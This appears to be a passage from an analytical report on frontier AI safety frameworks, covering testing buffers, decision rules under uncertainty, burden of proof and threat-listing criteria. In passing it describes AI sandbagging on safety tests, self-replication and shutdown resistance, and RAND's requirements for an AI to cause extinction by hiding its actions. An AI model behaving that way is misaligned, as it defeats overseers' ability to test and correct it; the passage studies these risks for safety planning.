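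The number six appears in both these policies and the worked example by coincidence. A sixfold increase in effective compute does not necessarily make a model six times as capable on any test or lengthen its time horizon sixfold. Google estimated that such an increase corresponds to a model only about 2 to 2.5 times as large.

Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in October 2024 because, according to its change log, the science of testing was too immature to determine precisely how large a buffer should be. That is a fair reason not to fix a number, but a buffer is still needed, and the 2025 policy left it to judgement. Anthropic would run a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, and would ideally finish within about a month. Its staff had to forecast informally how much results might improve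 before the next assessment. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer in charge could limit the next step in training to less than fourfold.

The 2025 policy also left little room for sudden capability gains. Anthropic asked whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible techniques for improving a finished model. It left some margin in case someone stole or modified the model in the following months, but said these effects were very difficult to estimate.

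Anthropic also changed how it extends its list of threats. In 2023 it promised to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. In March 2025 it withdrew this promise, saying that capability thresholds do not fall into neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It is therefore no longer committed to looking one level ahead, and the time between reviews depends on how often it upgrades.

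Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, has no numerical buffer. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses its models, the threats they might pose and the safeguards in place. It also promises to publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. These publication deadlines limit how out of date the public's information can be, but they don't show how often the company tests. Under the July 2026 version, a report can describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, so just before the next report the public's information could be seven months old unless something had triggered an extra update. If capability doubles every four months, it can grow by a factor of 3.4 in that time.

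Since the February rewrite, Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what its competitors do. It will delay development as needed if it has a significant lead, or if every competitor with a similarly capable model has shown strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them. In other circumstances, its models may keep improving while it builds a safeguard, so the buffer again has to cover that lead time as well as the testing interval.

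Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also gives no fixed multiple for testing. It sets "alert thresholds" meant to show that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and says Google may test more often or move those thresholds if progress is fast enough to make the buffer inadequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave similar wording a score of 10 percent for evaluation frequency. Its two complaints were that outsiders could not tell what the buffer was, and that a developer should not wait to notice a jump before testing, because by then the jump may be too large for its safeguards.

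### Smooth progress can still be sudden

All of this arithmetic uses a constant doubling time, but Google DeepMind researchers give a reason to doubt that it will stay constant. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) base their plans on "approximate continuity", which is roughly the assumption that general AI capabilities will not make large, discontinuous jumps if inputs such as compute and research effort increase fairly gradually.

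The approach proposed by Shah and colleagues depends on AI capabilities improving without large, sudden jumps as scale increases. If that holds, researchers can test safeguards on each generation of models and find mistakes as capabilities improve. They can prepare for what might plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale and leave more powerful systems for later. This sets the planning horizon by scale rather than by months. Shah and colleagues accept that the approach would fail if AI went in a single step from today's chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete.

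The assumption puts no limit on how fast capabilities can rise in calendar time. Research effort is one of the inputs, and AI systems could supply more and more of it. Shah and colleagues illustrate the feedback with a model from growth economics. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power c, then

dA/dt = θ c^λ A^(λ − β + 1)

Here λ describes how much additional research effort speeds up progress, β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves, and θ is a constant. If λ equals β, the doubling time stays the same. If λ is larger, each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before, so progress accelerates without any break in the curve. Shah and colleagues think this acceleration is plausible but consider the evidence on λ and β inconclusive. They also note that the model leaves out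 the need for large experiments, which would slow progress, and growth in computing power, which would speed it up.

Even mild acceleration greatly increases the warning needed. If the first doubling in the worked example takes four months and the pace stays steady, models gain 4.5 doublings over the eighteen months, a 23-fold increase. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, they gain about 5.7 doublings, or roughly 50-fold. If each takes 20 percent less, they gain just over ten, or more than 1,000-fold. These percentages are invented, but they show why D has to be a forecast for the period in which the developer will be building the safeguard, because a doubling time measured over the past year may be badly out of date.

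If a developer schedules tests by growth in effective compute rather than by months, testing speeds up automatically when progress does. In Anthropic's example, doubling the rate of progress turns ninefold annual growth in effective compute into 81-fold growth. A developer that tests after every fourfold increase would then test about every four months instead of every seven or eight. But if a safeguard still takes a year to build, effective compute grows 81-fold in that time instead of ninefold. Approximate continuity is therefore much more reassuring about testing than about safeguards. Shah and colleagues propose having AI take on more of the safety work, which would also shorten the lead time for safeguards. For software safeguards, this might keep pace with progress, but the developer would have to trust the AI's work when people had the least opportunity to check it.

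The assumption of approximate continuity is also about general capabilities, but a threat model depends on particular ones. A model's average score across many tasks can rise smoothly while its ability at one task rises abruptly. So a developer that accepts the assumption still shouldn't set J to zero.

### What a wide margin costs

With a four-month doubling time, a margin of 91 times triggers the alarm 26 months before models reach the threshold. If the developer applied its safeguards as soon as the alarm went off, customers would face more than two years of restrictions on models that could not do the harm. If progress slowed to one doubling a year after the alarm, that period would last six and a half years. If progress stopped, models would never reach the threshold and the restrictions would not be needed at all.

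Anthropic has already changed one threshold for a related reason. In 2023 it planned to require stronger safeguards for any model that succeeded at half of a set of tasks designed to show early signs of self-replication. By October 2024 it had concluded that those safeguards weren't necessary at that level of ability, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation.

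False alarms also give developers a reason to change their alert thresholds. Under the 2026 framework, Google may update an alert threshold that a model has reached if it judges that the risk remains acceptable and the critical level is still distant. This is reasonable when the threshold was too sensitive, but a company that wants to launch a product will be tempted to conclude that it was. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing both at the dangerous level and within a margin of it, and agreeing on the thresholds while designing the test. Experts may still disagree at that stage, but this does far less damage than a disagreement that starts after the results are in.

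The burden is much smaller if the alarm starts work on building the safeguards and they come into force later. Anthropic's 2025 policy took this approach to automated AI research, setting a checkpoint at a model that could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. By the time a model reached that checkpoint, the company aimed to have met, or nearly met, a higher security standard, and it would begin testing for the full threshold. In the worked example, a developer that has finished building the safeguard can wait to apply it until the gap to the threshold is 11 times. With a four-month doubling time, that is 14 months before the threshold.

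Early preparation still takes staff. Anthropic expected to need roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees working on security or closely related tasks to meet its higher security standard.

Better tests would allow narrower margins, because in the example E accounts for a whole doubling. Without them, a developer in the grey zone may have to apply safeguards without knowing how wide its margin is. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the safeguards whenever the company could not rule out the risk. Under this standard, less accurate tests mean that safeguards start earlier, and some of the restricted models will turn out to have been harmless.

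## How to decide when a threat's credibility is uncertain

A developer facing a threat of uncertain credibility has to decide whether a safeguard is worth adopting when nobody knows how large the danger is. Decision theorists have several rules for this, and the rules can lead to opposite decisions on the same facts.

In an invented example, a safeguard costs $0.2 billion and halves the chance of a harm that would cost $100 billion. If the chance of the harm without the safeguard is p, the safeguard saves 0.5 × p × $100 billion on average, which equals its price when p is 0.4 percent. A developer that counts the public's losses as its own should therefore buy the safeguard only if p is higher than 0.4 percent.

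The developer asks two experts to estimate p. One answers 0.05 percent and the other 2 percent, forty times as high. The developer has no reason to trust either expert more than the other. The table gives the results of four common rules.

| Decision rule | Result | Buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | p is about 1.0%, so the safeguard saves $0.51 billion | Yes |
| Geometric mean | p is about 0.3%, so the safeguard saves $0.16 billion | No |
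| Minimax regret | The largest regret is $0.175 billion from buying and $0.8 billion from not buying | Yes |
| Maximin | The worst outcome costs $100.2 billion with the safeguard and $100 billion without it | No |

### Why the rules disagree

The arithmetic mean adds the two estimates and divides by two, so nearly all of it comes from the worried expert's estimate. If the relaxed expert had answered one in a billion, the mean would still be 1.0 percent. The geometric mean multiplies the estimates and takes the square root, which gives their midpoint in terms of ratios, about six times the low estimate and a sixth of the high one. It is much more sensitive to the relaxed expert's answer. An answer of one in a billion would lower it to about 1 in 220,000, and an answer of zero would make it zero whatever the other expert thought.

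If exactly one expert is right and each is equally likely to be the one, the arithmetic mean of their estimates is the probability of the harm. The geometric mean suits cases where both experts accept the same chain of steps but have made different errors in multiplying the chances along it. Disagreements about AI catastrophe often concern which account of AI is correct rather than the multiplication, which favours the arithmetic mean. However, one expert can raise the arithmetic mean a long way by naming a high number, so the result depends heavily on whom the developer asks. With nine relaxed experts and one worried one, the arithmetic mean falls to about 0.25 percent and the developer should not buy.

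Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, without averaging the estimates. Regret is the gap between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost. If the relaxed expert is right, the safeguard saves only $0.025 billion, so buying it wastes $0.175 billion. If the worried expert is right, the safeguard would have saved $1 billion, so leaving it out costs a net $0.8 billion. The rule therefore favours buying. With two options and two estimates, it is mathematically the same as using the arithmetic mean, since both favour buying exactly when the average of the two estimates is above 0.4 percent. Their agreement is therefore not independent support for the mean. With nine relaxed experts and one worried one, minimax regret still favours buying because it uses only the extremes, while the arithmetic mean does not.

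Maximin compares only the worst outcome of each option. With a safeguard, the worst outcome is that it fails and the developer suffers the harm after paying for the safeguard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives a similar example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail, and it would harm animals that drink the water. If a dead lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst outcome is −17 with treatment and −12 without, so maximin favours leaving the lake alone. Minimax regret favours treatment, because the largest regret is 5 from treating the lake and 7 from doing nothing. Hansson regards maximin as the properly precautionary rule, but it would be a poor rule for AI because it rejects every safeguard that costs something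 and might not work. A developer could instead assume the worst probability, 2 percent, and compare expected losses of $1.2 billion with the safeguard and $2 billion without it. "Prepare for the worst case" can therefore mean assuming either the worst outcome or the worst probability, and here the first favours going without the safeguard while the second favours adopting it.

A developer might also decide to ignore any probability below a cut-off, say 0.1 percent. This changes nothing if the developer applies the cut-off after averaging the experts' estimates, because both means are above 0.1 percent. If the developer applies it to each estimate before averaging, the relaxed expert's estimate becomes zero, which barely changes the arithmetic mean but makes the geometric mean zero.

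The result of applying a cut-off also depends on how the analyst divides up the threats. Twenty separate routes to the same disaster, each with a chance of 0.05 percent, add up to about 1 percent, but an analyst who lists them one by one would ignore them all. A cut-off also leaves out the size of the harm. If the harm were $10 trillion and its probability 0.09 percent, the safeguard would prevent $4.5 billion in expected harm at a cost of $0.2 billion, but the developer would turn it down. A cut-off is more defensible as a way to save analysts' time, if they group related threats first.

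### When the estimate itself may be wrong

Each expert's figure also depends on the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. What its writers have really estimated is the chance of catastrophe if their own argument contains no serious flaw. The full probability has another part:

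P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a developer estimates that a threat has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm. Reviewers are 95 percent confident that the developer's analysis is sound, and they would put the chance of harm at 1 percent if it is not. The possibility that the analysis is sound contributes 0.95 in 10,000 to the overall risk, and the possibility that it is unsound contributes 5 in 10,000. The total is about 6 in 10,000, which is about six times the developer's estimate, and most of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

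Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often arguments are flawed. One analysis estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

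One way to estimate whether an argument is sound is to divide it into its theory, its model and its calculations, and multiply the chances that each is good enough. If each chance is 98 percent, the whole argument has about a 94 percent chance of being sound. In a weapons threat model, the theory might be that test scores reflect how much an AI model would help a real attacker. The argument's model would be the chain of steps leading to an attack, and the calculation would be the scoring. This theory is much less secure than the physics behind an asteroid forecast, so 95 percent confidence in an AI safety analysis may be too high.

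The test case in *Probing the Improbable* is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might create a dangerous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk in which a physicist put the odds of such a disaster below 1 in 10^40. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the argument behind that estimate is flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it is. The risk would still be only one in a trillion, but that is 10^28 times the stated figure. We can therefore learn almost nothing from a figure as small as 1 in 10^40 except that the physicists trust their theory.

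Ord and colleagues acknowledge that doubt about an argument can lower a probability estimate, but an extremely small estimate will usually rise, because nearly any alternative is higher. The same doubts would lower the worried expert's estimate slightly, from 2 percent to 1.95 percent. Some doubt remains however good the argument is, but a second, independent argument reduces it. If two independent analyses both put the threat at 1 in 10,000 and reviewers are 95 percent confident in each, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25 percent, and the corrected risk is only about 1.2 times the stated one. Two analyses based on the same tests would not reduce the doubt as much, because a fault in the tests would undermine both.

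The correction alone does not justify buying the safeguard, because six in 10,000 is 0.06 percent, still far below the break-even figure of 0.4 percent. To reach break-even, the reviewers would have to be only about 60 percent confident in the analysis, or put the chance of harm at about 8 percent if the analysis is wrong. The chance of harm if the analysis is wrong is the weakest input, because it would normally come from the same analysis that the reviewers are assuming has failed. Anyone who wants an alarming result can get one by raising this estimate, so a developer should report it separately and explain where it came from.

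### Precautionary principles

Sometimes nobody can give a meaningful probability. Precautionary principles are meant for such cases, and many came out of environmental disputes in which regulators had waited for proof of harm until it was too late to prevent it. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998, written by a group of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, went further by calling for precautions even before scientists have fully established cause and effect, and by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

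The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrow version. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would use maximin only when four conditions hold:

- Knowledge of the likelihoods is impossible or extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

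A moderately priced safeguard might meet the condition about gains. A halt to AI development would not, since many people care a great deal about what AI could do for them. The requirement that the threat be realistic is harder to apply, because the developer doesn't know whether it is. The philosopher David Resnik makes this requirement somewhat more specific by distinguishing plausibility from probability. For him, a threat is plausible if there are good scientific arguments for it, based for example on precedent, analogy or explanatory power, even if we think it almost impossible that it will happen. This test rules out fantasies, but many threats would still pass it.

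Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. As Steel reads them, they apply only when a precaution demands very little sacrifice and is sure to prevent the catastrophe, and nobody needs a principle to recommend such a precaution. Most real policies involve hard trade-offs. The safeguard in the example only halves the risk, so on his reading it falls outside Gardiner's rule. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the idea that precaution has a central version. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does, and that those practices cannot be ranked from weak to strong.

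To apply Steel's own principle, a decision-maker specifies a harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution. Uncertainty must not be a reason to do nothing about a serious threat. The standard of evidence should be the least demanding one that gives consistent advice, meaning that the rule that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it. Among the precautions that meet this requirement, the decision-maker should choose the least burdensome.

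The most important requirement is consistency, meaning that a rule must not forbid the precaution it recommends. A rule that developers should withhold any model that could possibly contribute to a pandemic fails this requirement, because withholding the model could also contribute to a pandemic if researchers would have used it to develop a vaccine. The developer has to raise the standard of evidence until the evidence supports the claim that releasing the model could contribute to a pandemic or the claim that withholding it could, but not both. For instance, the developer could require that testers have traced the steps of an attack and found the model useful at several of them. If blocking the model's answers on a few dangerous topics would then protect people just as well as withholding it, the developer should block those answers instead.

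Steel, unlike Gardiner, rejects a fixed test of realism because the side effects of a precaution may also pass it. Leaving out the test makes his principle more useful for AI, where restrictions have large drawbacks of their own, but it also lets two careful people apply the principle and disagree.

### Weak evidence and enormous stakes

All these rules face the objection that a sufficiently terrible threat could justify anything. Philosophers call the problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which a mugger with no weapon gets his victim's wallet by promising an enormous reward. The break-even calculation can be exploited in the same way. If someone claims that the harm would be $100 trillion instead of $100 billion, the break-even probability falls from 0.4 percent to 4 in a million, and making the claim takes no effort. Minimax regret is even easier to exploit if the developer applies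 it to outcomes rather than expected losses, because it then favours any safeguard that costs less than half of the harm it might prevent, however improbable the harm.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection does not apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. The paper compares the situation with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had warned NASA of a danger beforehand, also without large statistical trials to rely on, and the paper argues that decision-makers often have to work with rough probabilities based on expert judgement. This is a fair answer to someone who dismisses the whole subject as a mugging. But the probabilities are only as reliable as the people who estimate them, and forecasters' record on AI is mixed. A threat model also has to assess each threat separately, and a high estimate for AI disaster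 in general does not show that any particular route to it is likely.

Steel's consistency requirement is a better defence against claims that do rest on weak evidence. If a bare possibility is enough to justify a safeguard, an opponent can point to a bare possibility that the safeguard will cause a catastrophe, and the principle then supports neither course until one side has better evidence.

It also helps to consider how large a response the weak evidence has to justify. A thinly supported scenario of a huge disaster can justify a week of an analyst's time without justifying $0.2 billion in spending.

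### Who has to prove what

Under the cannot-rule-out standard, a developer must apply a safeguard unless it can show that a model has not reached the threshold. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which a product is restricted only after someone shows that it is dangerous. The developer has to meet a set standard of proof short of certainty, since nobody could prove with certainty that a model is safe. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer must apply the safeguard.

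The main benefit of requiring the developer to prove safety is better evidence. The developer has the model, the engineers and the test results, and the requirement gives it a reason to run good tests. If outsiders had to prove danger instead, the developer could protect itself by not looking for it, a point the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri makes about products in general. The standard also accepts more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, which suits a decision where a miss could be a catastrophe. Toxicologists do something similar when they take the dose that seems acceptable in animals and divide it, usually by 100, to set a limit for people. They aren't claiming that the larger dose is dangerous, and they can revise the limit when they learn more.

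Tests become less useful for deciding whether a model needs a safeguard as models get close to full marks. Suppose one new model in ten has crossed a capability threshold, and a developer can skip the safeguard if the chance that its own model has crossed is below 1 percent. Of the models that have crossed, 95 percent do well on the test, while only 20 percent of the harmless ones do. A model that does badly then has about a 0.7 percent chance of having crossed, so the developer can skip the safeguard. If, a few years later, 95 percent of the harmless models do well too, the chance stays at 10 percent whether a model does well or badly, and every new model needs the safeguard.

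A regulator who had to show a 90 percent chance of danger before restricting a model could never restrict one on the same evidence. Once a test stops distinguishing dangerous models from harmless ones, the burden of proof decides every case. This is uncomfortable for both sides. Developers pay for safeguards on models that are mostly harmless, and when the standard applies to every model, no one can infer from its use on a new one that the danger has grown. Anthropic's switch to stronger protections in May 2025 was an early use of the standard.

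Better tests are the obvious remedy, but a developer can also limit the damage by basing how thoroughly it has to rule out a threat on the cost of the safeguard. The $0.2 billion safeguard breaks even at a 0.4 percent chance of harm, so a developer that can show the chance is lower should be free to skip it. A $20 million safeguard with the same effect breaks even at 0.04 percent, so to skip that one the developer should have to show that the chance is below a threshold ten times lower. Constant triggering is tolerable for cheap safeguards, but with expensive ones the developer would repeatedly pay large sums because of a test that has stopped working.

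Arcuri suggests that both sides share the burden of providing evidence. People who want a restriction would first produce some evidence that the activity could do serious or irreversible harm, and the developer would then have to supply information about it. For AI, a critic might have to set out a plausible pathway to harm before the developer had to test for it. This would keep the list of threats manageable, but it would work only for threats somebody has already thought of.

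### Writing scenarios and pricing them separately

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that nobody has thought of everything. It divides catastrophic events into three classes: those that have happened, those that someone has imagined in detail, and those that "God alone knows". An analyst who studies only past disasters may conclude that nothing worse can occur. To avoid this mistake, the paper recommends routinely writing catastrophic scenarios, so that people imagine more of the unknown events in detail before they happen.

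An agency would write a scenario and send it to a separate group of insurance underwriters, who would estimate how likely the event is and how much it would cost. The agency would combine these figures with estimates from real events, publish the result and write another scenario. The US government's terrorism insurance programme already does something like this. It asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, although no such attack had ever happened. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI version in which a terrorist uses a model to make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. They also want scenarios to include a point where somebody could have prevented the disaster, which shows where a safeguard might go.

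Insurers separate the job of writing a scenario from the job of judging its likelihood because a vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is. Underwriters who did not write the story can read it sceptically and decide that the event would almost never happen.

The mathematical model treats disasters as sudden losses that arrive at random, at a rate of λ a year and with an average loss of ξ, so the expected loss is λξ a year. An analyst who does not use the process has some probability π of noticing the threat anyway, and so underestimates the expected loss by (1 − π)λξ on average. Suppose the underwriters expect a $100 billion disaster once every 200 years. The expected loss is $0.5 billion a year, and an analyst with a 30 percent chance of noticing the threat would underestimate it by $0.35 billion on average. The analyst would also underestimate the range of possible losses.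 If the analyst gets better at noticing threats over time, the process helps most in the early rounds. The agency should keep going as long as another round is worth more than it costs.

This result is less impressive than it looks. The model measures the analyst's error against the estimate that the process produces and assumes that the analyst cannot do better, so an analyst who leaves threats out must do worse. Carpenter and colleagues add random errors in the imagined losses but assume that these average out to zero. In practice the errors may not average out, because no disaster occurs that would show the underwriters they were wrong.

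Carpenter and colleagues also examine what happens if the underwriters panic. An analyst who ignored the scenario might then make a better decision than those who took it seriously, especially in the early rounds, when one frightening estimate has more influence on the total. The separation protects against this only if the underwriters become more accurate as the scenarios become more extreme. Carpenter and colleagues assume this in their favourable case, but underwriters have the least experience with extreme events.

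Other simplifications matter especially for AI. The model treats disasters as independent, but several attacks might follow soon after someone discovers a new technique. It also leaves out harms that build up slowly. And a misaligned AI might learn from published scenarios what people are ready for and choose something else, which would be a reason to keep some scenarios secret. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge these limits and do not report a trial of the process. Separating the writers from the underwriters would take little effort and seems worth trying, even for a developer that has no use for the mathematics.

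### RAND's attempt to disprove an extinction threat

RAND, an American research organization, studied whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try, and did not estimate the probability of extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", so one good counterexample would refute it. They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change.

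Nuclear weapons seemed insufficient to cause human extinction, because some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Disease was more worrying. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But the team thought a combination of engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone infected, though the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Carbon dioxide would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would, and industry can make them at scale.

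In every case the AI would need to aim for extinction, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding its actions long enough to succeed, and keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer concludes that causing extinction would be immensely difficult but not out of the question, and that someone could plausibly build an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps without meaning to.

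The greenhouse-gas scenario is close to the counterexample the team was looking for. Whether it refutes the hypothesis depends on how strictly one reads "conclusively". The list of four requirements is more useful, because people who disagree sharply about the probability of extinction can still agree to watch for those abilities, and safeguards could aim to deny an AI any one of them.

Extinction is also a very high threshold. A nuclear war that left a million survivors would not meet it, though it would be far worse than anything in the companies' threat models. The Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI would not have to kill everyone directly if it could first take control. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of its 9 million people, and an AI that had gained power over humanity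 could take as long as it needed to kill everyone else. One commenter replied that RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone. That defends the study, but a developer could not use it to dismiss loss of control, because the study did not cover that subject.

Vermeer does not think the possibility of extinction justifies shutting down AI development. He argues that people care too much about the benefits of AI to give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. A shutdown faces the same obstacle under Gardiner's condition about gains. Vermeer instead recommends measures that would be worthwhile anyway, such as reducing nuclear weapons, limiting the strongest greenhouse gases, improving pandemic monitoring and researching AI safety.

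### Sorting threats by the safeguard

A developer can avoid many arguments about probability by checking the safeguard's price first. The table uses the same $100 billion harm and two experts, and assumes each safeguard halves the risk.

| Cost of the safeguard | Break-even probability | Which expert would buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.02% | Both |
| $0.2 billion | 0.4% | Only the worried one |
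| $5 billion | 10% | Neither |

The experts' probability estimates differ by a factor of forty, but this affects the decision only if the safeguard costs between $25 million and $1 billion. If it costs less, the developer should buy it without waiting for the experts to agree. If it costs more, the developer should look for a cheaper safeguard, or keep the threat on the list and see whether the estimates rise.

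Within the range, the developer should next check the safeguard's lead time. Suppose the harm cannot happen for another eighteen months, and a study will show in twelve months which expert is right. If the safeguard takes six months to build, the developer can wait for the study before spending anything on it. If it takes eighteen months, the developer has to decide now, and the decision depends on whether it uses the arithmetic or the geometric mean.

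A developer may be able to buy even a slow safeguard in stages. Suppose design takes the first twelve months and costs $20 million, and construction takes six months and costs the other $180 million. If each expert is equally likely to be right, buying the whole safeguard now gains $0.31 billion on average, while paying for the design and building only if the study supports the worried expert gains $0.39 billion. A developer that prefers the geometric mean, and so puts the risk at about 0.3 percent, would lose $0.04 billion on average by buying everything now but gain about $0.09 billion by paying for the design first. Developers using either estimate should therefore start the design, even though they would disagree about whether to buy the whole safeguard now.

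This depends on the study producing a clear result. If the tests are saturated and the experts still disagree after a year, the developer will face the same decision, but with the design finished, it will be six months from having the safeguard instead of eighteen.

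## Which threats company frameworks and laws count

A developer will consider adopting a safeguard only if the threat is on its list. Company safety frameworks and a few laws set the tests for what goes on that list. None of the tests compared here sets a date by which a threat must become real, but several depend on whether anyone can foresee or measure the danger, which is usually hardest for the most distant threats. These documents show what companies and lawmakers intend, which may differ from what they do.

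The company tests share an origin. Meta published four criteria in February 2025. Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) credited Meta's framework as an influence and used five criteria. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) then described four similar features. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Meta, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

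| Document | Test for inclusion | Threats that are not yet real | Adding new threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable | Studies them on a second list if they fail a criterion | Reviews the list periodically and after significant new information |
| Meta, February 2025 | Plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable | Counts them if testers could simulate a scenario | Revises the framework |
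| Google DeepMind, 2026 | A foreseeable path to severe harm | Sets critical levels in advance, with earlier alert thresholds | Revises the framework |
| Frontier Model Forum, June 2025 | Added risk, large scale, a credible pathway, and fast or irreversible harm | Counts unlikely threats but warns against speculation | Applies the same four features |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The most severe harms, with four threat models as a minimum | Accepts a simple safety argument at first for one of the four | States its selection criteria in each Risk Report |
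| EU code of practice | Four named risks, plus others the developer identifies | Requires a safety margin that allows for later gains in capability | Requires developers to look for further risks |
| California's SB 53 | A foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or very costly damage from one incident | Counts them if they are foreseeable | Requires a yearly review of the framework |

### OpenAI's two lists

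OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, started from scenarios. It aimed to find the warning signs of "any catastrophic risk scenario we could reasonably envision" (quoted in Collman, Rogero and Brewer, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*). It tracked four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy.

The 2025 version replaced that aim with five criteria:

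- **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm.
- **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** A plausible threat model leads to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new.** Nobody could cause the outcome at that scale, with that actor or for that cost using existing tools, such as those available in 2021.
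- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

A capability that meets all five criteria becomes a Tracked Category, so OpenAI tests for it at each covered deployment and prepares safeguards. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability that fails a criterion but could contribute to severe harm can become a Research Category. For Research Categories, OpenAI develops threat models, works on ways to measure the capabilities, and publishes summaries where it can.

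OpenAI's research list includes autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. In 2023 this was part of model autonomy, a tracked category. OpenAI moved it to the research list, which provides less protection, because the threat model was not yet mature enough.

The research list still improves on near-term scoping. OpenAI starts work on these threats early, and it has already chosen a response to some of them. For example, if a model could deliberately underperform on safety tests, OpenAI would either find a way to overcome this or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. But a threat usually has to become measurable before the full set of tests and safeguards applies, so the safeguards will be late if the capability appears before a good test exists.

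Warnings can also come late for threats that a framework tracks. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement is met by either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If "several" means four, the company would have made 20 months of progress at the 2024 pace before the second sign appeared. OpenAI calls this second sign a lagging indicator and promises to halt further development at the threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. The halt would protect against later models but not those that had already appeared. OpenAI has since promised to rewrite the framework, following the incidents of 2026.

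### What the criteria leave out

Persuasion appears on neither of OpenAI's 2025 lists, and two of the criteria help explain why. Testers can measure whether a model changes people's minds in an experiment, but it is much harder to say how strong an effect would endanger a country. The damage would also probably build up over many conversations and elections, which would give people time to respond.

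Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models in its 2025 policy, but left them out of its commitments because the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" (quoted in Collman and colleagues). Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, and developers who sign the EU code must assess it as one of four named risks. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the code's drafters had seen much the same evidence about persuasion, so their disagreement is about what a framework is for.

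It makes sense to treat fast harms differently because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, they typically come without adequate warning, so a developer may have no time to respond once they begin. With a slow harm, people can notice the damage and change course, but this works badly if each step is small and hard to reverse, as when a government gradually hands decisions to AI systems until nobody can do the work without them. OpenAI's wording would include such a threat as "irremediable", but someone would first have to show that the harm could not feasibly be reversed, which is difficult before it has happened.

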